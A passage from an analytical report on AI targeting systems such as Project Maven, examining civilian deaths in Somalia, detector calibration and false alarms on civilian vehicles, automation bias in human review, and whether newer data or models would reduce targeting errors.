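Individual cases can't show whether Maven changed the overall risk to civilians, so Airwars compared all the strikes it had recorded in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) lists the numbers from Shabibi's article. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those numbers.

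| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

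The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The reported shares are consistent with 9 of the earlier strikes and 32 of the later ones harming civilians. With those counts, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The counts are also minimums, and they depend on how thoroughly people in Somalia reported each strike.

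A change of policy can explain the jump from 64 strikes to 153, which is too large to plausibly be chance. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), strikes there no longer required near certainty that noncombatants would not be injured or killed. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, said the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more widely.

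These changes make it very hard to isolate Maven's effect. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so they covered only part of the earlier period but all of the later one. One would expect looser rules to increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI. Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and adds that the increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster.

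Maven may also have been switched off for part of the later period. Kraus says the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they gradually began to use it and found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. Some of the 153 strikes therefore probably took place without Maven, though how many is not public.

Even if Maven did increase the harm, Somalia would be a poor example of a detector failing in a new place, because the first models were trained on Somali footage. More likely causes would be those models' many false detections and the attitude of the people using them. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

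A drone strike in 2018 killed a civilian woman and child in a truck. In an investigation published by The Intercept (2023), the Pentagon acknowledged the deaths but found that the strike had followed standard procedures. AI is not known to have played a role. The case shows that officials can define error narrowly. According to experts cited by The Intercept (2019), relaxed targeting standards may have led the military to count some of the civilians it killed as combatants.

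The same comparison would be harder to make today, because in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and its assessments of civilian harm. That leaves local witnesses and outside monitors to count the casualties. The command still publishes a count of strikes, which *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports as of the end of November. The total works out to about nine strikes a month, compared with about six in the two years after Maven arrived.

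### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of military AI argue that it will protect civilians because it detects things that people miss. After the Kabul strike, a member of the Maven team wrote that the ten victims "would have been alive" if resistance at Google had not delayed the effort to use AI on drone video feeds. Another key member said an algorithm would never have taken the shot in a 2011 friendly-fire attack, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

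A machine can be worse than a human at recognising targets. Soldiers recognised tanks more reliably than Maven did in a comparison that Bloomberg reported in 2024. The claim about Kabul is harder to judge. The people watching already had the car on their screens, so detecting it again would not have helped. A program would have had to recognise the containers as water jugs, or detect the children and get someone to stop the attack in time. Palantir's statement gives no figures. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how".

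In a 2022 CNA study, Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski start from the ways civilians have been harmed and look for programs that might prevent such harm. One would watch the area around a target and warn if more people appeared. Another would compare the images used to estimate civilian casualties with newer ones and point out changes, such as extra vehicles near a building. A third would warn the crew if a civilian vehicle had taken the place of the one they were following on screen. A fourth, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments, would recognise symbols such as the red cross.

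Some of these programs closely match real failures. A warning about people near the target might have saved al-Rawi, if nobody had noticed him. A program that compared images over several years might have prompted someone to look again at the school in Minab. CNA also examined the Kabul strike and concluded that AI could possibly have helped avert it. None of the four would clearly have helped at Barisha, where the crews could see the van and the question was who was inside. CNA similarly points out that precision weapons do not protect civilians whom an attacker has mistaken for a military target.

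In the video, Maven detected a shepherd much faster than an analyst had, which is some evidence that such warnings are technically possible. But Bateman and Manson discuss the same ability as a way to find targets. Manson says Maven began to pick out people in Afghanistan whom human screeners had not seen on video. Whether such a detection protects the person or leads to an attack depends on what the operators do with it.

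Mistakes also have different consequences in the two uses. If a program that warns of civilians mistakes a rock for a child, the crew loses a few seconds or calls off a strike it could have carried out, whereas if a program that looks for targets mistakes a farmer's pickup for an armed one, the crew may kill the farmer. An army can therefore give the warning program a low detection threshold and accept many false alarms. Distribution shift remains a danger, because a program trained on images of dusty villages may fail to detect people in front of jungle, and a crew that has learned to rely on it may take the absence of a warning to mean that nobody is there.

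Over a whole campaign, the number of strikes matters as much as the risk of each one. With 153 strikes in Somalia instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep total deaths at 25. The war in Iran is far larger, with 7,800 targets struck by late March 2026, according to an official count cited by Manson. If one in 200 of those targets had been struck by mistake, that would be 39 mistakes. A detector that made each decision more accurate could still lead to more civilian deaths if commanders used the time it saved to attack more targets.

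Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly summarizes the public record, although we can't conclude from the Somali figures that Maven increased harm either. CNA's case is more persuasive than Palantir's because it concerns programs that would be built to protect civilians, while Maven's main purpose is to find targets. In 2022, CNA saw no armed forces seeking to field equipment to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian casualties that year, but by 2026 Just Security described the Pentagon's capacity for this work as "gutted".

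## Can the system or its operator tell that a detection is wrong?

A false alarm can be caught before it leads to an attack. The detector may give it a low confidence score, another program may mark the vehicle as unlike anything in the training data, or a person may look at the image and reject the detection. The software checks often fail on civilian vehicles that resemble military ones. A person's accuracy depends on what they can see and how long they have to decide.

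### What a confidence score is worth

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the detections it scores at 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error measures how far a detector falls short of this. Testers sort its detections into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its precision. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

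expected calibration error = Σ (detections in bin ÷ all detections) × |precision in bin − average score in bin|

*Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) uses a version that counts detections instead of images, because a detector can report hundreds of objects in one image. The table applies the formula to invented results for 1,000 detections in each theatre.

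| Detections in bin | Average score | Correct in training theatre | Correct in operating theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 52% | 20% |
| 300 | 0.75 | 74% | 30% |
| 500 | 0.95 | 94% | 45% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | **1.4 points** | **45.5 points** |

An analyst could reasonably treat a score of 0.95 as close to certain in the theatre the training data came from, but more than half the detections with that score are wrong in the theatre where the system is used. They look the same on the screen. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would still leave 275 false alarms among 500 detections. The gap between confidence and accuracy was even larger in the Air Force's missile program, at about 65 points.

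A low calibration error can also be misleading, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a detector reports 100 tanks and 100 technicals, each with a score of 0.8. If all the tank detections are correct but only 60 of the technical detections are, 80 per cent of the 200 are correct and the calibration error is zero. Testers therefore need to calculate the error separately for each class. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors cope with new surroundings, adds that the error can vary with the size of the object and its place in the image.

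Calibration can get much worse even when the classes stay the same. In an experiment described in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network learned to read digits from two collections of images. Its calibration error was about 1.5 per cent on those collections and 16.2 per cent on a third collection.

Scores can be too low as well as too high. *LEVIRDet* (2026) used overhead images to test detectors that search for whatever object a user names in words. Their performance usually fell quickly as the threshold, the minimum score for reporting a detection, was raised, so many of their correct detections must have had low scores. The thresholds that developers generally recommend can hide most of the objects in such images, while very low thresholds can let in many false alarms.

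### Why scores stay high on an unfamiliar vehicle

Many networks divide the score among their classes with the softmax function, which uses a raw number z for each class:

score for class i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a detector has five classes, one of them "technical", and gives a gun truck a raw number of 5 for "technical" and 1 for each of the others. The truck's score for "technical" is then 0.93. A farmer's pickup carrying a water tank fits none of the classes well, and gets 2 for "technical" and −2 for each of the others. Its score is also 0.93, because the score depends only on the differences between the raw numbers.

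Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that a score comparing the known classes with one another shows which class fits best, not whether any of them fits well enough. Some detectors, including recent YOLO versions, avoid this problem by scoring each class separately. But if their training images contained no pickups with water tanks, they were never trained to give one a low score.

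Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident scores, divides all the raw numbers by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers both scores in the example from 0.93 to 0.65. Engineers choose the constant using labelled images, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that the method assumes these images resemble the ones the detector will process in use. Labelled images from the new theatre would give a better constant, but the gun truck and the farmer's pickup in this example would still have the same score, so an analyst couldn't use it to tell them apart.

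### Checks for unfamiliar vehicles

The simplest check rejects anything with a score below a strict threshold. Chen and colleagues tried this on photographs of aircraft, with a classifier trained on 50 types and tested on those and 50 others. The threshold rejected 47.5 per cent of the familiar aircraft but still accepted 87 per cent of the unfamiliar ones that scored 0.9 or higher.

A stronger network made this problem worse. It accepted and correctly identified 50 per cent of the familiar aircraft, compared with 10 per cent for an older network, but it also accepted 87 per cent of the high-scoring unfamiliar aircraft, compared with 48 per cent.

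Chen and colleagues propose a stricter check on the class that the network has chosen. It compares the new image with training examples and asks whether:

- the image is close enough to examples of that class
- it is closer to them than to examples of any other class
- most of its nearest neighbours belong to that class
- it is clearly closer to the average of that class than to any other average

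The method takes only the worst of the four results and combines it with a measure of how badly the image fits the training data as a whole. It accepted only 7 per cent of the high-scoring unfamiliar aircraft, but it also rejected 70 per cent of the familiar ones. If such a check rejected 70 of every 100 real gun trucks, a commander would probably relax it or switch it off.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from the US Navy and Air Force tested a simpler distance check on radar images of military vehicles. They trained networks on simulated images of ten vehicle types, with random noise added. Each network's last hidden layer turns an image into 256 numbers, which work like coordinates. The check measures the distance from a new image to its nearest training example, and flags the image if that distance is greater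 than for 99 per cent of the training data. The ranges in the table cover the four networks they studied in detail.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from familiar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
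| Household objects or pure noise | 100% | No correct class |

The check correctly flagged images that had nothing to do with the task, but it was a poor guide to whether the network was right. It also flagged most of the simulated images without noise, which the networks nearly always classified correctly. Among the real images from familiar angles, the networks misclassified between 8 and 24 per cent of those the check passed as familiar. The check was of some use on these images, since the networks were wrong about twice as often on those it flagged as on those it passed. Rainey and colleagues conclude that it can't replace measuring accuracy.

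Engineers can also train several models and look for disagreement. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations* groups the models' boxes that mark the same object and averages their scores, counting 0 for any model that drew no box there. If three of five detectors give a pickup a score of 0.9 and the other two don't detect it, the average is 0.54, which might fall below the threshold.

Combining models works only if they make different mistakes. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, combined 25 networks to separate ten types of target from other vehicles in radar images. They measured how often a random target would score higher than a random vehicle of another type. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With only simulated training images, one network reached 82 per cent and all 25 combined reached 80 per cent. When the training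 set also included 250 real images, combining the networks raised the result from 91 to 95 per cent.

Twenty-five detectors trained on the same desert footage may all have learned that a long object in a truck bed is a gun. If so, their agreement that a load of irrigation pipe is a gun would be little better as evidence than one detector's result. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of detectors for self-driving cars, also found that a combination of several models was still overconfident before correction.

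A detector must also find an unfamiliar object before any check can examine it. In experiments with everyday photographs, Montoya and colleagues found that the checks correctly identified only about 14 per cent of the unknown objects that resembled known classes. In a newer comparison, *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), the best detector found 39.2 per cent of the unknown objects in the most demanding test.

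These results may not carry over to drone or satellite images. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, says that recognizing unfamiliar inputs in remote sensing has "received relatively little attention". The radar experiments come closest to the military task, but none measured how often a check stops a civilian pickup from being labeled a target.

### Why a farmer's pickup passes as familiar

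All these checks look for vehicles that are unlike the training data, so they can miss a civilian vehicle that resembles an armed one. In drone video, the gun on a technical may take up only 16 to 32 of the vehicle's 1,000 or so pixels. If the old footage was full of white pickups carrying guns, a farmer's white pickup carrying pipe is close to many training examples.

A new type of enemy vehicle may be much further from the training examples than the farmer's pickup is, so a distance check could flag a genuine military target as unfamiliar and pass the pickup. A stricter check would reject more real technicals along with the farm trucks, much as the stricter aircraft check rejected most of the familiar aircraft.

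When a gun and a pipe look the same on camera, no check that uses only the image can show whether the detection is wrong, because the missing information is about the place and the people in it.

A distance check might still warn of a problem across a whole theatre. If a detector normally flags 1 per cent of vehicles as unfamiliar and suddenly flags 40 per cent, the images have changed in some way. In Rainey's experiment, networks sometimes performed well despite such a change, so the warning would be a reason to test the detector again, not proof that it was failing.

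### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives the example of American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and a later inquiry found that operators had no way to question the sensor readings.

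The most relevant experiment is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

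In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These rates include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, but this is probably too high. The calculation covers 516 rounds, roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. But people do sometimes reject good advice. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft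 down.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested "under these conditions" as when they said testing was still under way, although the advice was equally accurate in both cases. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. But if an army tells its analysts that a detector has passed extensive tests, and those tests used footage from an earlier war, the analysts may defer to it more than they should.

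Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Analysts who have seen a detector do well for months in one theatre may therefore be slow to notice when it starts to fail in another.

The experiment probably overestimates how well real reviewers do, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In Maven Smart System, the yellow box is already on the screen when the user looks. But the task may also have been harder than real work, because participants had at most ten seconds and were not trained analysts. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook a target that the software has failed to report.

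Time pressure doesn't always make people follow a machine more often. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7 per cent of cases, the experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

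### What the reviewer can see

Public descriptions of Maven mention the boxes drawn around detected objects, but don't establish how much of the surrounding video a reviewer usually watches. Suppose a review screen shows only a cropped image, a label and a score. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a crop of 64 by 64 pixels covers 6.4 metres on each side, just enough to fit a pickup. The reviewer would not see the farmhouse the truck came from, the field it is driving towards or anyone standing nearby.

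A reviewer who sees only the crop has the same evidence as the detector. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian pickups, and a person would misjudge 5 per cent of them from the same images. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about 0.25 per cent of the pickups. But if both misjudge the same pickups, such as those carrying loads of pipe, the figure could be as high as 5 per cent, and the review would catch almost none of the detector's errors. A reviewer who sees the label "technical" before judging the image is more likely to repeat the detector's mistake.

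Earlier video would help the operator check the detection, because it might show people loading pipe at a farm. A second sensor or a report from someone who knows the road might also help. The score of 0.93 adds little, since it comes from the same image and may be badly calibrated in the new theatre.

### Review time in the Iran campaign

The 2026 campaign against Iran began with roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

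The number of people who reviewed these targets is not public. The table assumes a team of 20, the size of the Army targeting team in the exercises before the war. It also assumes that each person spends a full 12-hour shift on review every day, and that one person checks each detection. That gives the team 14,400 minutes a day:

minutes per detection = 14,400 × precision ÷ real targets needed per day

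The formula includes precision because reviewers also have to check false alarms. If only one detection in three is correct, they check 3,000 detections to find 1,000 real targets.

| Real targets needed per day | Time for each if every detection is correct | Time for each if one in three is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 342 (campaign average) | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
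| 1,000 (first day) | 14 minutes | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 5,000 (highest reported capacity) | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 58 seconds |

These assumptions leave time for a real check even on the first day, but they are generous, because a targeting team also has to choose weapons, estimate civilian casualties and consult lawyers. If the team could spend only a fifth of its time checking images, the 4 minutes 48 seconds would fall to 58 seconds. A larger team would have more time, and fixed sites that analysts had studied before the war might take less time to check.

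By the same formula, if distribution shift in a new theatre halves a detector's precision, reviewers have half as long to check each detection, even though more of the detections are wrong.

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged people in Gaza as suspected militants. Kane and Chaudhry repeat a +972 Magazine report that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of that report. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Lavender is weak evidence about vehicle detectors because it selected people by searching databases.

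### When do reviewers catch mistakes?

The strongest counterargument is that trained people doing familiar work are less easily misled. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across earlier research. Many of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker bias, and four others found none.

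The pathologists performed better overall with AI than without it, even though it sometimes misled them. Soldiers recognised tanks better than Maven did in the 2024 comparison, so they should be able to correct some of its errors, especially obvious ones such as a cloud labelled as a school bus.

A pickup full of pipe is harder to judge, and extra time may not help a reviewer who has no new evidence, as the repeated reviews of old images of the school in Minab showed. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs prompt users to verify a suggestion independently. An army could apply this by asking the reviewer to classify a vehicle before seeing the detector's label, and by requiring a second source before anyone nominates it as a target.

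None of these experiments measured how many civilian vehicles military analysts wrongly accept as targets when they have ample time and separate evidence. Those conditions plausibly help analysts catch wrong detections, but how much they help in practice is unknown.

A reviewer's value also depends on how many false alarms they receive. Suppose reviewers accept every real target and, like the cadets, 8.3 per cent of the wrong suggestions. In the earlier search-area example, they would receive 36 real targets and 8 false alarms from inside the boundary. They would accept less than one false alarm on average, which would raise precision from 82 to 98 per cent. From outside the boundary, they would receive 4.5 real targets and about 500 false alarms. They would accept about 41 of the false alarms, so nine in ten of the targets they accepted would still be civilian vehicles.

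## Would newer data or newer models remove the error?

Newer data and newer models can correct many of a detector's mistakes, but no published test shows how much they reduce false alarms on civilian vehicles. Any reduction would also help the people who check detections. If the detector in the search-area example had a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, reviewers would accept about 4 false alarms from outside the boundary instead of 41.

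### Footage from Ukraine

An obvious remedy is to train on newer footage, and Ukraine has a great deal of it. In March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian and allied companies could train targeting models on millions of drone videos. According to the news site DroneXL, the videos include strikes, surveillance and targets trying to escape, and Ukraine has already used them to train Delta, its battlefield command system. In June, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the US firm Enabled Intelligence would train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage.

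Newer images help, as the WILDS satellite test showed. A detector trained on Ukrainian video should also recognise Russian armour in snow better than one trained on Afghan video. But false alarms depend on how many ordinary civilian vehicles the footage contains, and front-line footage probably contains few. Many residents have fled, crews fly where they expect to find the enemy, and an attack drone starts its dive after its pilot has chosen a target.

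Soldiers also drive many of the civilian vehicles that do appear. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that both armies use such vehicles for much of their transport to and from the front and mostly keep armoured vehicles further back. An annotator who labels a van in a strike video "military" will often be right. But a network trained on thousands of these videos could learn to label vans as military, just as the network in the desert example learned to label pickups as hostile. A developer might even make vans a target class on purpose, a possibility that concerns Calibre Defence.

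More hours of the same footage wouldn't correct the error, because soldiers would still be driving the same share of the vans on film. Surveillance video from roads far behind the front would be more useful, but the amount of such video in the archive is not public.

Combat footage also goes out of date quickly. Video from 2025 is unlikely to show the zebra-striped trucks that Russia was using by July 2026. The view can differ too, because small attack drones film a vehicle from close range as they dive at it, while surveillance drones usually film from much higher. An army fighting in an Asian or African city in 2036 with a detector trained on this archive would be relying on footage from an old war in Ukraine.

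A centre at Ukraine's defence ministry manages the archive, so companies can train on the videos but cannot take them away. This helps keep sensitive material secure. But if a company later finds that its detector mistakes bread vans for targets, it will probably need the centre's help to find the videos that caused the error.

### Training on look-alikes

Developers can also add civilian vehicles to the training set, and look-alikes are the most useful ones to add. Many detectors learn from each example in proportion to the error in their score:

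error = score − correct answer

The correct score is 1 for a vehicle that belongs to the class and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose a detector scores a hatchback 0.01 for "technical" and a farmer's pickup with a water tank 0.93. Both should score 0, so the errors are 0.01 and 0.93, and the pickup pushes the network's raw output for "technical" down 93 times as hard. Thousands of hatchbacks may therefore teach the network less than a few hundred pickups carrying tanks, cages and pipe.

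*SAMChat* (2025) used civilian examples in this way for a model built to find surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images. Its developers collected images of known or suspected sites, which a military imagery expert helped check, and added images of ordinary terrain and residential areas to train and test the model against false alarms. Few houses look like a missile site, so look-alikes such as fuel depots would make a harder test. The developers also added 100 civilian images to check whether the model wrongly labelled them military. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 100 images could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

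Filming traffic at random is a slow way to collect look-alikes. If one vehicle in 500 is a pickup carrying pipe, a camera has to record about 100,000 vehicles to capture 200 such pickups. It is quicker to run the existing detector on local traffic, have people check what it flags, and train it on its own false alarms. The video should include night, market days and the harvest, because some look-alikes appear only at certain times and the detector can't flag vehicles that aren't in the video.

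Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRS-10K* that expert labelling of satellite images of military sites is expensive. Ordinary traffic is easier to label in one respect, because annotators can do it accurately without intelligence files. If only 1 per cent of local pickups are hostile, an annotator who labels every pickup without a visible weapon "civilian" will be right at least 99 per cent of the time. Annotators still need to know what a weapon looks like in the images and what could be mistaken for one. Somebody from the district might recognise a water seller's pump that a foreign contractor would take for a gun mount.

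If the camera can't separate a gun from a pipe, adding civilian examples to the training data lowers the scores of both gun trucks and pickups carrying pipes. In the earlier example, 11 per cent of the pickups with a long object in the bed were hostile in the operating theatre. A detector trained on that mix would give each of them a score of about 0.11. At a threshold of 0.5, it would stop flagging the 495 civilian pickups with a long object, but also miss all 60 hostile ones. A commander worried about gun trucks might then lower the threshold to 0.1, which would bring back all 495 false alarms.

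### Rendered vehicles

Developers can create images of vehicles they rarely manage to photograph. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle. They placed 3D computer models in varied scenes and rendered 150 images of each type, changing the angle, distance and surface texture. They also adapted an AI image generator to each type, using 8 or 24 real photographs, and had it produce another 150 images.

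They tested every version of the detector on the same 449 real photographs. The table gives the mean average precision, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50 per cent.

| Training images | With 8 real photographs per type | With 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| AI-generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and AI-generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
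| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Trained on the 2,250 rendered images alone, the detector scored only 26.6, far below its score with 120 real photographs. Adding the rendered images raised the score by 15 points with 120 real photographs but by only 5 points with 360, so they helped more when real photographs were scarcer.

This is partly because rendered images differ from real ones in ways a detector can pick up. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, explain that rendered images tend to vary less in fine texture. The images may also lack a real sensor's characteristics, a cluttered background or unexpected objects. Adding a few real images may help by correcting shortcuts that the detector learned from flaws in the rendering. Several studies in their review found that varying the lighting,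 background and pose often helps more than making the images look realistic.

The same methods could produce hundreds of synthetic farm pickups with pipes, cages and storage tanks. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Snel and colleagues improved vehicle detection in drone images by inserting more vehicles of the less common types. But TNO's 15 vehicle types are all military, and most of its photographs are close-ups. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether synthetic civilian vehicles would reduce false alarms in drone video.

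An army with plenty of combat footage might add rendered images of only civilian vehicles to its training data. A detector could then learn to classify real-looking vehicles as military and rendered ones as civilian. It would do well on test images made the same way, but in use every vehicle is real, so it might flag ordinary traffic as military. Developers can reduce this risk by including real and rendered images of both military and civilian vehicles.

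Developers also have to think of an object, such as a water tank, before they can render it. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that wider training coverage doesn't guarantee that a detector will work in a new place, because developers can't easily predict what will appear there.

### Retraining for a new place

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a smaller set of images, usually in small steps so that it keeps most of what it has learned. In TNO's experiment, for example, researchers took a detector trained on everyday photographs and adapted it to military vehicles. An army could do the same with a few hundred labelled images from a new district, including its civilian traffic. This addresses distribution shift more directly than training on footage from another war, because the images come from the area where the army is operating.

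Local images may still cover only a few roads in one season. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that one type of detector performed well on unfamiliar images after training on massive datasets, but much worse after training on smaller ones. A detector closely fitted to one valley might therefore perform worse in another.

Armed forces have also tried retraining during a mission. In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States held a trial in Wiltshire under AUKUS, their defence partnership. TWZ's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* reports that the three countries retrained target-recognition models while the drones carrying them were flying, and exchanged models between British and Australian drones. The Australian defence department called the live retraining a world first. The vehicles on the ground included tanks, infantry fighting vehicles,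 self-propelled howitzers and military robots.

The trial is good evidence that armed forces can update a model in flight. But the official statements gave no accuracy or false-alarm figures and didn't mention civilian vehicles, so they don't show that the updated models made fewer mistakes. Thomas (2026) writes in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones.

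A fast update can help when the enemy changes how its vehicles look, but it can also introduce new errors. If developers retrain a detector on 50 pictures of zebra-striped army trucks, it may recognise those trucks again, but it may also learn that stripes mean "military" and flag a delivery lorry with striped paintwork.

Labels are another problem, because nobody may have time to check them during a mission. Some training methods use a model's own confident detections as labels. In the earlier calibration example, the 500 highest-scoring detections include 275 civilian vehicles. Retraining on those detections would train the network to classify these vehicles as military, and could make it more confident in the same mistakes. One person checking a detection every minute would need more than eight hours to correct the labels.

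A quick trial of the new version on a few dozen civilian vehicles would reveal only large problems. The earlier version's test results may not apply to the new one, because retraining can change how the network responds to any vehicle. Each update therefore needs its own full test.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. It doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of classes, so it can describe a vehicle as a pickup carrying pipe even if nobody created a class for that. It can also take account of the vehicle's surroundings, such as a farmyard.

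In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) combined a small vision-language model with a detector that searches for whatever a user names in a text prompt. The detector searched clips from the video game *Battlefield 6* for tanks, and the vision-language model then checked the frame with the highest detection score. In 15 clips, the detector had mistaken a lorry, an excavator or a light armoured truck for a tank. Two versions of Qwen each rejected all 15 mistakes, and two versions of Gemma rejected 14 and 12.

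This evidence is promising but slight. A model that rejected all 15 could still be accepting nearly one in five such mistakes. None of the 15 clips showed a real tank as the detected object, so a model that always answered "no" would also have scored 100 per cent. The Qwen models picked out the working tank in all five scenarios of a separate test, so they were probably not answering "no" every time. But they only had to decide whether a vehicle was a tank, so rejecting an army lorry was as correct as rejecting an excavator. The smaller Qwen model also took 5.7 seconds per image, long enough for a vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour to travel 95 metres.

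*RRS-10K* more closely tests whether models can tell military from civilian. Lai and colleagues tested 43 vision-language models on satellite images of military scenes from 24 countries. One task was to judge attributes such as whether a site was civilian, military or dual-use. The models averaged 61 per cent on this task. Gemini-3-Flash scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 30 per cent, which is about the score expected from guessing among three answers.

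These scores may be a poor measure of false alarms. Phi3-Vision, a small model with only average results across all the tasks, scored highest, at 97 per cent. Since the images were all military-related, "military" was probably the right answer most of the time, and a model that nearly always gave it would have scored well. A model that answered "civilian" or "dual-use" more often would have scored lower, even if it raised fewer false alarms on ordinary sites. The models were also classifying whole sites, so the task didn't measure how well they classify vehicles.

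The models did much worse at marking the position of an object described in words. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 50 per cent, and the average was below 5 per cent. Several otherwise capable models scored zero, possibly because they gave coordinates in a different format. Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2025) also noted in *An Analysis of Multimodal LLMs for Object Localization in Earth Observation Imagery* that such models had struggled with fine-grained detection, including in overhead images. Newer models have improved at finding objects in general. GPT-6.1 Terra scores 85 per cent at locating and naming objects in Roboflow's *Vision Evals*, though this does not test whether it can tell military from civilian vehicles from above.

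Changing the type of model doesn't fix a weak test either. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) adapts a vision-language model to the MSTAR radar images. Its dataset has only one vehicle of each type, and the same vehicle appears in both the training and test images, at angles only two degrees apart. The only plainly civilian vehicle is a bulldozer, so a model could score well by recognising that particular bulldozer or the grass around it.

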